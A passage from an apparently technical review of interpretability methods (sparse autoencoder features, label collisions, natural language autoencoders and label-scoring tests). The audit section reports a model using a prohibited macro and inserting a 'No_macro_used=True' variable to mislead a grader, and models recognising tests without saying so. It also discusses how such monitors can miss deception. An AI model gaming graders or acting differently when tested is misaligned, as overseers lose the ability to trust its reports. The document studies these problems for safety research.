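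Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability for individual features. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small older model, and estimated each feature's reappearance probability as

*p* = (number of other SAEs with a direction at least 0.7 similar) / 95.

The average was about 0.75, but most features reappeared in either nearly every SAE (stable) or almost none (unstable). Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. 39% of unstable features' labels mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

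Together, the unstable features still covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, so their directions were not random, but each SAE divided that region differently. If two features with the same label come from such a region, the subject they share may be real even though the boundary between them arose by chance in that run.

Redundant features may still be important. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features that contributed most to the total activation were more redundant and harder to interpret than the rest.

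Stability also depends on how many features the SAE can use per token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable when the limit was 64, 56% when it was 128, and almost none when it was 256. The percentages from these studies aren't directly comparable, because the models, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match differ. Anyone relying on a particular boundary should measure its stability in the SAE they are using.

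### Testing a pair of features

A researcher can make three comparisons to check for differences between two features with the same label, such as two "plural nouns" features from one layer.

Two features with the same label can be compared first by the texts on which they are active. The researcher runs both over a large sample of ordinary text and collects the cases in which only one is active. A scorer then tries to sort unseen cases using labels that contrast the two features, as with two clusters of text. The texts should be whole sentences, since testing isolated words would not have revealed what feature 7546 responds to. If the sorting fails, it is worth checking less visible properties, such as the next token or the meaning of an encoded string.

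The second comparison is between the two features' effects under steering. Using the same coefficient for both can be misleading, especially if they are in different layers. A fairer method is to find the range of coefficients over which each feature reliably changes the output without the text breaking down, and to compare the features within those ranges. Each setting needs several samples, and steering with a random feature would show how much the text changes for unrelated reasons.

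The prompts should also vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that features involved in tasks such as copying can have effects that change with the prompt, so testing on only one prompt could make two similar features look different or hide a real difference. The researcher also shouldn't discard the feature that responds more weakly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that some split features rank low because they activate more weakly but still steer the model effectively.

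The third comparison requires training more SAEs with different seeds and looking for both directions in each. Even four extra runs would be useful, because a feature that reappears half the time has only a 6% chance of reappearing in all four. If neither direction reappears, the researcher can check whether combinations of the new features reproduce both. If they do, this suggests that the region is stable but the boundary between the two features is not. When retraining is too expensive, statistics from a single run can help. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six such statistics ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time.

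| Result | What to do with the labels |
|---|---|
| A rule sorts new texts correctly, and both features reappear | Keep the features separate and put the rule in the labels |
| The features are active on the same texts but have different effects | Keep them separate and describe the effects |
| There is no rule, the effects are similar, and the boundary changes between runs | Treat them as one group |
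| There is no rule, but the same boundary keeps reappearing | Keep them separate and investigate further |

A boundary that reappears isn't necessarily meaningful. If absorption caused the gap at "state", the same incentive would be present in every run and could produce the same gap each time. Feature 1544 would also have fallen in the last row if it had reappeared in other runs before anyone decoded its strings. People monitoring a model don't have to settle such cases, because they can treat activity in either feature as a warning. To steer the model, though, they have to test each feature's effect, since they may not be able to tell from the label which one will make the model write about tea.

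## Rebuilding a model's activations from words alone

If a set of labels captured everything that distinguishes its features, someone could work out from the labels and a piece of text alone which features should be active, then add up their decoder directions to reconstruct the model's activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on one layer of Pythia 160M. The result was about as bad as deleting the layer's output.

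### Replacing a layer with its labels

They started with a transcoder, a close relative of an SAE. Instead of rebuilding the activations it receives, a transcoder takes in what enters an MLP and predicts what comes out, so it can do the MLP's job while the model runs. Theirs computes

output = *W*₂ TopK(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *W*ₛ*x* + *b*₂,

where *x* is the input to the MLP. The first matrix, *W*₁, and the constant *b*₁ give each of 32,768 features a score. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores and sets the others to zero. The columns of *W*₂ are the decoder directions, so *W*₂ adds up the directions of the 32 active features. *W*ₛ is a shortcut that handles whatever part of the MLP's behaviour a simple linear map can capture.

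The experiment replaced the scoring step with labels:

1. An explainer wrote a one-sentence label for each feature, using Paulo and colleagues' pipeline.
2. Llama 3 8B read one label and one piece of text at a time, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token fitted the label. Paulo and Belrose averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability that Llama gave to each.
3. They rescaled these predictions, kept the 32 highest and multiplied them by the decoder directions.
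4. They put the result back into Pythia and measured how well it predicted the next token.

They measured the loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. On these texts, the intact model had a loss of 3.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 4%. Even with the correct activations, the transcoder raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on a quarter of the data. When all the activations came from labels, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero raised the loss by a similar amount. An SAE on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results.

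They also replaced only some of the features and left the rest with their true activations. When they chose the features whose labels had the highest detection scores, the loss was again close to the loss from setting those features to zero. The loss was higher when they chose features at random.

Labels can do worse than zeros because a wrong activation adds a wrong direction. Label collisions provide a simple example. Llama sees only a label and a text, so two features with the same label get the same prediction on every text. Suppose five features share the label "plural nouns", each is active on different nouns, and their directions are at right angles. On "managers", one of them should have an activation of 1 and the other four should have 0, but the predictor has to give all five the same value *a*. The squared error is

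(1 − *a*)² + 4*a*².

If *a* is 0, the error is 1. If *a* is 1, the error is 4, so a confident prediction is four times as bad as no prediction. The error is lowest, at 0.8, when *a* = 1/5. When *n* features share a label, the lowest possible error is 1 − 1/*n*. For a label that covers a hundred features, that is 0.99, barely better than making no prediction.

### Why 99% specificity is too low

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity. Only 32 of the 32,768 features are active at once, so a small error rate on the 32,736 inactive features produces far more false activations than true ones. A label can have low specificity whether or not another feature shares it, and Paulo and Belrose did not count how many features share a label.

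| Specificity | False activations | Share of predicted activations that are true, if the predictor finds all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 6,500 | 0.5% |
| 99% | about 330 | 9% |
| 99.9% | about 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | about 3 | 91% |

The measured average was around 80%. A label with 99% specificity would score very well in most detection tests, which use similar numbers of active and inactive texts, but here it would produce ten false activations for each true one.

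EleutherAI found the same problem in a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of about 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. Specificity was about 90%, so the predictor wrongly marked about 13,000 inactive features as active. Even at a threshold of 99.9% confidence, it selected about 170 features, and these almost never included an active one.

The labels did contain useful information. A randomly chosen active feature got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen inactive one about 82% of the time. That rate would be respectable in many settings, but here it means that more than 23,000 inactive features (about 18% of 131,000) outrank an average active one.

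### Trading false activations for missed ones

The rescaling in step 3 is called quantile normalization. Llama predicted high activations far too often, so Paulo and Belrose forced each feature's predictions to have the same distribution as its true activations:

new prediction = *Q*(*F*(old prediction)).

*F* converts a prediction into its rank among all predictions for that feature, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. *Q* converts that fraction into the true activation with the same rank. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, only about the top thousandth of its predictions stay above zero.

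Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and Llama gives high predictions on 2,000 texts, including 8 of the right 10. Normalization leaves only ten predictions above zero, which removes at least 1,990 of the positive ones. If the 8 correct predictions have the highest values, they all stay above zero. If they are scattered at random among the 2,000, each has a 0.5% chance of staying above zero, and the feature will probably be inactive on every text where it should be active. Normalization never changes the order of the predictions, so it can't recover a correct one that ranks below many false ones.

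Without this step, the loss was like that of a barely trained model, and replacing even 20% of the features ruined Pythia's performance. The step removed most of the false activations, but also many of the true ones.

The comparison with zeros depends partly on how well the rescaling worked. Paulo and Belrose estimated *F* from 10,000 texts and *Q* from 10 million tokens. With only 1,000 texts for *F*, the loss was much worse. When they took *Q* from the test texts, the labels did better than zeros. This isn't a fair test because it uses information about the right answers, but it suggests that better calibration would help. They expect that using 100,000 texts would beat zeros, but 10,000 texts had already required 328 million predictions.

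### Whether the labels or the predictor failed

Pythia 160M is very small by current standards, Llama 3 8B is a modest predictor, and a one-sentence label has little room for qualifications. A failure could therefore result from the predictor's limitations.

EleutherAI's results suggest that the predictor was a minor part of the problem. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter Llama with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the share of active features it found from 42% to 44%. The labels mattered more. The smaller model found 34% with labels written from only the strongest examples, and 42% with labels written from examples across the whole range of activations. Giving it each label's detection score raised the figure to 57%, probably because it could then rely more on the accurate labels. These comparisons cover only two sizes of one family of models, and a current frontier model might do better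 with the same labels.

The labels were especially poor for predicting how active a feature was. Even when EleutherAI tested only active features, the correlation between predicted and actual strength was about 0.2. A reader given the label "plural nouns" has no reason to expect the feature to respond more strongly to "managers" than to "cars".

There is some evidence that confusion between near-duplicate features does not explain the false activations. EleutherAI matched the predicted features with the truly active ones so that their decoder directions were as similar as possible. The results were not much better than under the strict measure, as they would have been if the predictor had usually picked a close neighbour of the right feature. Many of the labels were apparently too broad in general. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing explainers pairs of highly similar features to get more detailed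 labels, much as Toponymy does with clusters.

### An autoencoder that uses English

Another approach describes whole activations instead of labelling features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model, the verbalizer, describes a single activation vector in text, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from that text. An NLA has no dictionary of features. Sviatoslav Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

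Both models begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer the activation came from and reads only these passages. A final linear step turns its activations into an estimate of the original activation.

Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of ordinary text and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes its own texts and gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from those texts. A penalty limits how far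 the verbalizer drifts from its initial style.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt vectors) / (average squared distance of the original vectors from their mean).

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

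This result is much more encouraging than the experiment on Pythia, but the two are not directly comparable. FVE measures closeness between vectors, while Paulo and Belrose measured the effect on the model's predictions. The NLA's two models are also trained together for their task, whereas Llama was not trained for its task. And the NLA can use up to about 500 tokens to describe one activation, while the labels were one sentence per feature.

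The extra length seems to matter. FVE fell substantially when a language model compressed the NLA's texts to two or three sentences, but paraphrasing them, translating them into French or shuffling the passages caused only small drops. So most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words, but a short summary can't hold all of it, and a label of a few words would presumably lose even more.

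### What the texts get wrong

The reward does not depend on whether a text is true, and the texts contain many false statements. For a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, the verbalizer's text quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that does not appear in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, the text named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Opus 4.6 texts for errors by having Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims and compare them with the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, and wrong claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the texts for several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore advises reading for themes and repeated points.

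A reader who follows this advice, trusting "Korean dynastic records" but discounting the name of the king or the chronicle, replaces a detailed text with an over-broad label. Two activations that differ only in which king they represent would look the same to that reader, even if the verbalizer had described both correctly.

The false details can also help reconstruction. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but among false claims, deleting one related to the subject hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. A mention of the wrong chronicle apparently helps the reconstructor find the right region of the activation space. These differences were averages, too noisy for checking individual claims with the reconstructor.

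### What Anthropic found with them in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. The clearest success involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the verbalizer's texts mentioned Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka, and well before the model wrote any Russian. The team then suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is strong evidence because the examples don't depend on the NLA.

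In another test, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on its own result. A separate method that traces how features affect an output supported this account.

Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that prohibited macros, and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The verbalizer's texts described this as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's output never mentioned misleading a grader.

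The team also looked for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript if a grader found test awareness in the text for any of them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, and less than 1% on real conversations with users. The exact rates are hard to interpret because a single token is enough to count a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one text in a thousand, with each error independent, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by accident, but that wouldn't explain the large gap between the benchmark and ordinary use.

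The measure also moved in the expected direction in three further checks. It was higher on tests than in ordinary use, it rose and fell when the team steered the model towards or away from test awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that this state need not be a belief about being tested, because a state that represents artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks.

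The published examples support their objection. For example, the text "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as evidence of awareness on SWE-bench. A model could recognise the format of a well-known benchmark without concluding that it is being tested. If the grader labels both the recognition and the conclusion "evaluation aware", that is a label collision, and it matters because only the conclusion would give the model a reason to behave differently.

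NLAs also helped in an auditing game, in which an AI investigator had to find out why a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. The model had learned dozens of habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, from documents about supposed flaws in the systems that score AI responses during training. According to Anthropic, investigators without access to the training data found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one. SAEs trained on the same kind of generic data revealed individual habits, including adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

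This may not be a clear success at describing activations, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model and already had the information about scoring flaws in its weights. It could have added that information from its weights when given an activation about chocolate. The text would then describe more than the activation contained, although an investigator may not care, since the information came from the misaligned model either way. The layer also mattered, since an NLA for a later layer produced text about specific habits but not the motive.

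### False texts that rebuild activations well

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) summarises a replication from the summer of 2026 that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test whether good reconstruction requires plausible texts. A language model judged whether each claim in the verbalizer's texts was plausible, given the input and general knowledge. It judged 21% of the claims plausible after the usual first stage of training, and 7.6% by the end of the second stage.

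The replication also included an NLA whose first stage used deliberately false summaries.

| Summaries in the first stage | Plausible claims after the first stage | Plausible claims at the end | FVE at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| Deliberately false | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made plausible claims roughly ten times as often as the other. So a user could not tell from FVE alone which one to believe.

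The decline from 21% to 7.6% is less conclusive, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw nothing similar in the Claude models. The rate of false claims in those models' texts stayed roughly flat during the second stage, and the texts became more useful on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small (accuracy for Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%). The difference may be due to the Claude models being much more capable than Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï also points out that whether a language model can validly judge plausibility remains an open question. The near-tie in FVE between the two Qwen NLAs is harder to dismiss, because any error in the judge would have to account for a tenfold gap.

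Šekrst and Geld explain that this can happen because a text can identify an activation for the reconstructor without describing it correctly. If the verbalizer wrote "Paris" whenever the input concerned Rome, the reconstructor could learn to treat "Paris" as meaning Rome and rebuild the vector perfectly, but a person reading the text would be wrong every time. The first stage of training and the penalty on style make the texts fluent, which makes such errors harder to notice.

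### Trademark or copyright

Denamganaï tested how much a single false claim affects reconstruction, using a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 real conversations. He treated the NLA's own text for each conversation as true and compared it with up to eight alternatives. The reconstructor turned each text into a vector, and the text whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the real activation counted as the better match.

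The true text won all 320 comparisons against texts from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with one claim changed, where guessing would give 50%. In one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The altered copies also worked about as well as the originals for finding the right activation among 40, succeeding 94.9% of the time compared with 95.0%.

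The geometry shows why one word has so little influence. The rebuilt vector was typically about 22 degrees away from the real activation. Changing one token moved the rebuilt vector by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error *e* would satisfy

cos *e* = cos 22° × cos 1.6°,

which gives about 22.06 degrees. Denamganaï measured an average increase of 0.06 degrees for the false copies. Light paraphrases that kept every claim intact increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. The score therefore penalises a true statement in new words more than a false statement in the old ones.

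The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations and one NLA, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be 50%. The comparison also assumes that the NLA's original text was right, though these texts are often wrong. All the altered claims were about the content of the conversation. Claims about what the model plans or intends matter more for safety, but they can't be checked against a transcript.

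Denamganaï treats the reconstructor's performance as an upper limit on what a human monitor could achieve, because the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer and the test gives it access to the real activation. That limit seems doubtful for the trademark example, because a person can easily tell "trademark" from "copyright" and will choose correctly if the text is right. The experiment does show that the verbalizer's training reward barely favors the right word.

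The reconstructor's output may also contain more information than the scoring method uses. A small classifier trained on that output distinguished original texts from cosmetically altered ones 90.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% for cosine similarity. Denamganaï had not yet tried the classifier on the texts with false claims.

### What good reconstruction guarantees

Reconstruction does place a limit on collisions. If two activations get exactly the same text, the reconstructor returns the same vector for both, and it can't be close to both unless they are close to each other. At an FVE of 0.7, however, this limit is loose. Let *V* be the average squared distance of activations from their mean. The average squared error is then 0.3*V*, and two activations with that much error each can be as far apart as

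2 × √(0.3*V*) ≈ 1.10 × √*V*.

Two random activations are typically √(2*V*), or 1.41 × √*V*, apart. Judging by the score alone, two activations could therefore share a text while being 77% as far apart as a random pair. At an FVE of 0.95, the figure would be 32%.

In practice, NLAs do better than this limit requires, since their texts pick out the right activation from a large set. Chalnev's version did so 95.7% of the time among 1,000 candidates. But a rough summary of each conversation is enough to tell unrelated ones apart, and Audrey Anurin, whose work Denamganaï also discusses, found that the published NLAs largely summarise the input. It is harder to distinguish activations from similar conversations, or from the same conversation with a different intention behind it.

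A verbalizer can also leave out a small but important difference with little effect on its score. If a feature for deception accounts for 0.5% of the variance in a model's activations, a verbalizer that never mentions deception loses at most about 0.005 of FVE. It would get a larger reward for describing the format of the text correctly.

Readers can also miss differences that affect the reconstruction. Most meaning-preserving rewrites in Denamganaï's tests had little effect, but 5% moved the rebuilt vector by more than a quarter of the distance to the vector for another conversation. A person would consider those rewrites equivalent to the original and couldn't tell from the wording which ones they were. Such differences are easier to miss in long texts, because a transcript of a thousand tokens can produce half a million tokens of description. Whoever condenses these descriptions into a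 few findings has to decide again which differences to keep.

Denamganaï proposes adding a reward for texts that favour a true account over similar false ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates claims one by one and compares the original reconstructor's score with that of an independent one. An independent reconstructor would expose a private convention, such as using "Paris" to mean Rome, unless it had learned the same convention.

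A verbalizer can also describe the difference between two activations directly. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the result to a verbalizer. Its descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the altered models, and training the verbalizer further on such differences improved its results on models it had not seen. However, a secret word is unusually easy to name, and the correct answer is known in each case. The same subtraction could be tried on two features that share a label, but nobody would know in advance whether there was a difference to find.

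## Tests of whether a label fits its feature and no other

Rebuilding activations tests thousands of labels at once. To test a single label, a researcher can compare the inputs it describes with the inputs on which the feature is active. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how much depends on the method of comparison. Their example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" neuron in a vision model is active only on the first three. Three common scores for a label are

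recall = (active images that fit the label) / (all active images),

precision = (active images that fit the label) / (all images that fit the label),

intersection over union (IoU) = (active images that fit the label) / (all images that are active, fit the label, or both).

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/2 = 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| pet | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/3 = 1 |
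| animal | 3/3 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |

Recall can't rule out "animal", because it doesn't count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo against the label. Precision has the opposite weakness, so "dog" gets a perfect score. Only IoU gives "pet" the single highest score. This is the formula McCann uses for the overlap between two features, applied here to a neuron and a label.

People who check a label only against a feature's strongest examples are measuring recall, often without realising it. They see only cases where the feature is active, so a broad enough label will always pass.

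### Checking the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks. The first removes half of a correct label's cases at random, which makes the label too narrow, like "dog". The second adds random wrong cases until the label covers twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad, like "animal". A reliable score should fall in both checks. The team ran them on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of the neurons in every test.

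Five of the 18 scores passed: IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), the area under the precision-recall curve, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation. Recall never fell when the label became too broad. Precision fell for only 46% of real neurons when the label became too narrow.

Most of the failures occur because the typical neuron or feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a broad label fits those 10 and 10 others. The IoU is 0.5, but balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 0.9995 because the label correctly excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive texts. An SAE keeps nearly all its features inactive at any moment, so its labels are especially likely to score well despite being too broad.

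Several common practices failed the second check, including top-and-random sampling, which takes half the test inputs from the examples with the strongest activations and half at random. Correlation fell for more than 99% of real neurons when calculated on all the data, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random active input gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one, also failed. Tests that generate new inputs from the label have the opposite bias, towards narrow labels, because a few generated inputs can't cover everything the label describes. This supports the suspicion that SAEExplainer's training reward, which comes from generated texts, can make labels too narrow.

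Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, because a score can pass the checks and still be poor. They scored every neuron with every candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while recall reached 0.67 and correlation with top-and-random sampling reached 0.66. Precision had failed a check but reached 0.80, close to IoU at 0.81. A failed check therefore doesn't always mean much worse results in practice.

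### How scorers test the labels of SAE features

For SAE features, a language model usually decides whether a text fits the label. Paulo and colleagues compared six ways of using one.

| Score | What the scorer does with the label |
|---|---|
| Detection | Reads five whole texts and picks those on which the feature is active |
| Fuzzing | Reads texts with some tokens marked and picks those with the marks on the right tokens |
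| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is on each token; the score is the correlation with the true activations |
| Surprisal | Reads a text after the label, to see whether the label makes the text easier to predict than a stock label does |
| Embedding | Ranks texts by how similar their embeddings are to the label's |
| Intervention | Compares how well the label fits text that the model wrote with the feature raised and text that it wrote normally |

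OpenAI researchers introduced simulation in 2023 to score labels for single neurons. With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, simulation on 100 texts per feature costs about $3,600 for 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. These two cheaper scores agree with people about as well as simulation does. Human ratings of how well labels fitted the texts had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only about 0.33 with the surprisal and embedding scores.

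A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that a label names the right word but omits the context, which may be the only difference between the feature and many others for the same word. Suppose a feature for "the" in mathematical writing is labeled just "the". In fuzzing, the marks are on "the" in the active texts and mostly on other words in the inactive ones, so the scorer does well. In detection, nearly every text contains "the", so the label doesn't help the scorer pick out the mathematical ones.

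The intervention score covers features that are easier to describe by their effects. For a given prompt, it is

log *p*(label | text written with the feature raised) − log *p*(label | text written normally),

averaged over many prompts. Raising any feature far enough makes the output monotonous and easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength, which they measure by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token predictions. In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. For some features, the problem is therefore that the label describes the wrong side of the feature, its input instead of its output.

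### Random texts and harder ones

Paulo and colleagues compared labelling methods using, for each feature, 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not. Because the two groups are the same size, detection accuracy estimates balanced accuracy, which failed the check for broad labels.

Suppose a feature is active only on texts about cats, but its label is "pets". If 200 texts in a million are about cats and 1,000 are about pets, the label's precision and IoU are both 0.2, because four out of five texts that fit the label don't activate the feature. But random inactive texts rarely reveal the error, as with EleutherAI's "stop" feature. Only 800 of the 999,800 inactive texts are about other pets, so a random sample of 100 has a 92% chance of containing none, in which case the label gets a perfect detection score.

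Testing on random texts catches overly broad labels that describe something common. Most 32-token snippets probably contain a plural noun, so "plural nouns" should score poorly on detection if the feature is active only on plural nouns in algebra. The test misses labels that are too broad within a rare subject, and a large SAE has many features for rare subjects.

The remedy is to choose inactive texts that resemble the active ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select inactive sentences this way and report that they are better at showing that a label is wrong. They also found that these harder sentences exposed biases in existing labelling methods. In the example, sentences about dogs and hamsters would bring the scorer's accuracy on inactive texts close to zero, while the label "cats" would still do well.

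*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of labels that includes hard cases, which are texts that activate a similar feature but not the labelled one. For each SAE, the test covers the 100 features whose removal damaged the model most and 100 random features. The scorer gets up to 50 texts that activate the feature, 50 random texts that don't, and up to 50 hard cases, chosen using features with similar decoder directions. Two language models, from Qwen and Mistral, write labels and test each other's. Reporting results separately for the random texts and the hard cases is useful because a much lower score on the hard cases suggests that the label also describes the similar features. A single average would depend on the proportion of each kind of text.

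*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives near misses to the explainer too, pairing each image that strongly activates a vision-model neuron with a similar image that activates it only weakly. When the explainer receives both, it tends to write more specific labels because it can rule out whatever the images share.

Testing labels on hard cases is still far from standard practice. For example, *DECODE*, a November 2026 study of 16,384 features, scored three labels per feature using inactive texts drawn at random.

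### When the feature is at fault

A low score on hard cases doesn't always mean that the label is too broad. A feature may be active on some texts about cats and inactive on nearly identical ones. In August 2024, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly reported in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early results from Anthropic, that this happened often. A "flower" feature might be active on a description of one kind of flower and inactive on a description of another. They note that either the feature does not match a clear concept or its description is too imprecise.

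Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these possibilities by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini fifteen texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In statistics, "sensitivity" usually means recall, but this measure is closer to precision in the pets example because it is the share of texts fitting the pattern that activate the feature.

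One study tested 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (about one in sixteen) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they were inactive on at least half of the texts that resembled their own examples. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less. Detection can easily miss low sensitivity because its active texts all activate the feature by definition, and its random inactive texts are rarely about the same subject.

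Human judges called 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of real texts that did activate it. But the team had kept only 2,061 of 10,000 features, removing those that were too rarely active or that often became inactive when the examples were shortened. The result may not hold for the removed features.

Low sensitivity makes a label collision harder to interpret. If two features labelled "flowers" are each active on half of all flower descriptions, the division may follow a rule that better labels could state, or it may be arbitrary, like the split between the "thunder" features. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger, so arbitrary splits may be more common in larger SAEs. In early trials, adding machine-written labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate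 the feature. They attribute this to labels that were too general, which suggests that the labels left out information contained in the examples.

### How much scores depend on the pipeline

Even a fair test is of little use for comparing two labels if its result changes when someone repeats it. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the whole process of labelling and scoring for about 250 features each in Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B, an open model. They changed one thing at a time and measured reliability as

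reliability = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within a feature across repeats).

A value of 1 means each feature always gets the same score. Values below 0.5 are regarded as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. The table gives the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
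| Random choice of active examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most reliable score overall, but its reliability was still poor when only the random choice of examples changed. The ten features with the best detection scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. Some of the variation between collections of texts may be real, because a feature can be clear in encyclopedia articles and confusing in code, but that doesn't explain the variation between two draws from the same collection.

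Low reliability can also mean that the features have similar true scores, since the formula compares noise with the differences between features. Either way, if one "plural nouns" feature scores 0.70 and another 0.75 in a single run, a researcher can't conclude that the label fits the second one better.

Average scores are much steadier than scores for single features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a standard automated labelling test five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The average score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. Scores for single features could still be noisy, because if each varied by 0.1 from run to run, independently of the others, the average over 1,000 features would vary by only 0.003. The scores can therefore be good enough to compare whole SAEs but too noisy to compare two features, as someone investigating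 a collision has to do.

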